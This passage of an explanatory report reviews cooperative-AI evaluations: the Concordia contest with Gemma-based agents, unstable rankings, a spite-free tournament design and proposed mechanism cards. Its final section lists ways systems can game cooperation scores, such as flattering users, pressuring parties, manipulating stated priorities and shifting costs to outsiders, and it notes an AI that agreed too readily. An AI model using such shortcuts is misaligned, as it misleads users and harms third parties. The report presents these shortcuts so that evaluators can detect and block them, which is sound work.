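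Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, investigated whether the best entries were good at cooperating. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social skills it demanded, such as reciprocity or following conventions. The researchers' model predicts an entry's score by multiplying together one number for each of seven demands. If the scenario makes a demand, the number is the entry's estimated ability to meet it. Otherwise, it is the entry's "base chance", or how well it does without that demand. Because the numbers are multiplied, strength in one skill can't make up for weakness in another.

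The high-scoring entries had higher base chances, but some lower-scoring entries were better than some of the leaders at reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues suggest that top teams may have gained their lead in scenarios where cooperation brought little advantage.

A high base chance could also reflect general skill, so it does not prove that a team exploited the scoring. The labels were also crude, since some of the original 16 always appeared together and the researchers kept only those that were associated with lower scores. Still, organisers can use the method as a practical check by comparing an entry's results in scenarios that require cooperation with its results in those that don't.

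### The Concordia contest

The next competition replaced video games with conversation. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe a contest held at NeurIPS in 2024, for which 197 people registered and 25 teams submitted final agents. Agents describe what they want to do in ordinary language, and a "game master", also run by a language model, decides what happens. There were five settings:

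- Friends choose a pub, each with a favourite, and some pubs close unexpectedly.
- Fruit merchants haggle over prices.
- Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning while others strike.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and their leaders have to win over their own people.
- Reality-show contestants talk, then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken.

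The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well for itself only by finding gains for others too. This lets them measure cooperation by an agent's own score, without deciding whether one character's points are worth as much as another's. The measure fails in any scenario where an agent can score well without benefiting others, and Melting Pot shows how entrants can find such scenarios.

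Every entry ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that richer teams could not buy an advantage. Teams wrote the surrounding code for functions such as memory and planning. They practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 new ones, in both resident and visitor modes.

The average score was 0.426, where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest possible scores in each scenario. Scores varied widely, and the average in one scenario was close to 0.9. Agents had the most trouble when they needed to persuade others, follow conventions, negotiate, coordinate or discourage antisocial behaviour. Each of these demands lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

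The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, published in March 2025, reports that 15 of the 25 submissions beat the best baseline. A simple "rational agent" supplied by the organisers did better than many submissions. A later analysis by Smith and colleagues found that only five were significantly better than this agent, so most of the others' leads could have been due to chance.

The rankings were unstable too. The five leading agents and the rational agent went on to a final in which they played each other. These are their places by Elo rating, a system from chess that updates each player's rating after every win or loss:

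| Agent | First stage (of 26) | Final (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| In2AI Megamind | 1st | 6th |
| fluffyagent | 2nd | 2nd |
| super_agent | 3rd | 4th |
| taehun_cgcal | 4th | 1st |
| loss_aversion_agent | 5th | 3rd |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 16th | 5th |

The agent that did best when placed with the organisers' characters came last, below the baseline, when placed with strong entries. Three other ways of combining the final results ranked that agent fourth and the baseline last. In the first stage, the eventual winner ranked anywhere from second to thirteenth, depending on the method.

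Several entrants reported that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, which suggests that they had overfitted the agents to those scenarios. The model also sometimes lost track of its goal or produced irrelevant text. Models are far more capable now, so the average score is a poor guide to what current agents could achieve. Overfitting to practice scenarios is likely to remain a risk for any team.

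Google DeepMind released a new version of the underlying software in August 2025, and the Cooperative AI Foundation recommends it for building evaluations in *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0*, but the foundation does not appear to have announced a second contest. The nearest equivalents in 2026 involved human participants. The *GLEE Competition at IAB@NeurIPS 2026* invited agents to play live bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games with other agents and with humans, and the league described in ANAC's *HAN*, which finished in August, tested negotiating agents on human partners. Neither mainly tests mutual benefit, since an agent that excels at persuasion, for instance, may help only its own side.

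### Why rankings can reward harm

A tournament that ranks entrants against each other can penalise the cooperation it is meant to find, as Caspar Oesterheld argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* (July 2026). Suppose one entrant has 50 points, a rival has 52, and the first can give up 1 point to reduce the rival's score by 5. Doing so leaves them with 49 and 47, so the first entrant overtakes the rival even though both have lost points.

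Paying entrants in proportion to their points would remove the incentive. But organisers would then be paying people just for entering, and they still couldn't control how much prestige the winner gets.

Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants at random into two groups. Each entrant plays only against the other group, and the organisers rank it only within its own. An entrant then can't improve its own rank by hurting an opponent, because the two are ranked separately.

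The main drawback is that scores would be less precise, because with 40 entrants, each would face 20 opponents instead of 39. Outsiders could also undo the benefit by running all the entries against each other and publishing their own table, or by comparing scores across the groups. Publishing only the rankings would make this harder, but readers then couldn't tell whether second place was close to first.

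Oesterheld expects spite to matter little in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, where entrants have few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much themselves, and to matter more in complex games or with few entrants. With only two entrants, taking a point from the other is as good as gaining one. The Concordia final had six agents and a complex setting, so spite could have helped an entrant, although there is no sign that any tried it.

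Splitting the groups removes entrants' reason to want their opponents to fail, but it doesn't give them a reason to help. The Melting Pot contest, for example, ranked teams on how their agents did among the organisers' background agents, so a background agent's low score didn't in itself benefit a team. The teams' agents still harmed the background agents when doing so earned points. Organisers who want to reward mutual benefit have to count the partners' results as well.

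### A card for each mechanism

Contests compare agents, but someone building a marketplace also has to choose between arrangements such as contracts and mediators. AI companies often publish a model card with each new model, which explains its purpose, how they tested it and where it falls short. Tewolde proposes a similar "mechanism card" for each way of sustaining cooperation, with five kinds of information. Here is how one might look for a mediator that issues the refund and deletes the review if both parties delegate to it:

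| What the card discloses | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure it needs | Control over both the payment and the review |
| Formal model and guarantees | Nothing happens unless both delegate, so neither can lose by delegating first |
| Implementation tested | The exact rules, and which AI models acted for the parties |
| Measured performance | Each side's points with and without the mediator |
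| Observed safety failures | Accurate bad reviews disappeared, and later customers lost a warning |

The third line matters because a guarantee applies to the mechanism as specified, while the results come from one version of it. A card for the mediators in *CoopEval*, for example, would have to record that the agents chose them by vote. The last line is the hardest to fill in honestly because a developer can report only the failures it looked for, and tests would not normally include the customers who read the reviews.

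The card would therefore be more useful if it also listed what nobody had tested. Tewolde and his colleagues plan to test whether cooperation survives stronger agents without exposing weaker ones to exploitation, whether mechanisms that support useful cooperation also make collusion easier, and how well those mechanisms work against deceptive agents. Until they have results, a card should say that these questions are open, so that marketplace operators don't assume a system without a warning has passed such tests.

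### Raising the score without helping anyone

Once a score decides which system wins a contest or a contract, developers will train and adjust their systems to raise it. They need not intend to cheat. A learning system repeats whatever earned a higher score before, and a team that edits its agent after each trial run does much the same by hand. Each of the measures above has a shortcut:

| Score | Shortcut | Check |
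|---|---|---|
| Share of disputes settled | Press parties to accept anything | Compare each deal with having no deal |
| Satisfaction | Flatter users, or tell them that no better deal exists | Calculate the best deal separately |
| Points for stated priorities | Persuade users that they care most about what they got | Record priorities before users meet the system |
| Gain over having no system | Make it harder to reach a deal without the system | Measure the baseline somewhere the developer doesn't control |
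| Evenness | Take points from the better-off party | Check that each party gained |
| Joint gains | Pass costs to outsiders | Measure the outsiders' results |

Systems already do things close to some of these shortcuts. Bergen and Kraus's first AI, for example, agreed with students too readily. Training it on user ratings alone would have given it little incentive to challenge them more.

Hidden test cases help, but they did not prevent overfitting in either contest. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that their hidden scenarios were too similar to the practice ones. New cases therefore need to differ in kind, for example by adding a third party the deal could hurt. Organisers also need to replace the cases as developers learn what to expect.

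Adding the measures into one score would bring back the original problem, because a large gain elsewhere could offset harm to one party. It is safer to set conditions that a system must meet before anyone compares scores. Two reasonable conditions are that no party ends up worse off than without the system, and that the parties' total gains exceed any losses to outsiders. If outsiders lose 4, Mia and Tom's deal of 6 and 3 meets the first condition but fails the second. Deal B would only break even. Deal A would meet both conditions, with a net gain of 1, but Tom would gain nothing, so a tester who wants everyone to benefit must also require that each party gains.
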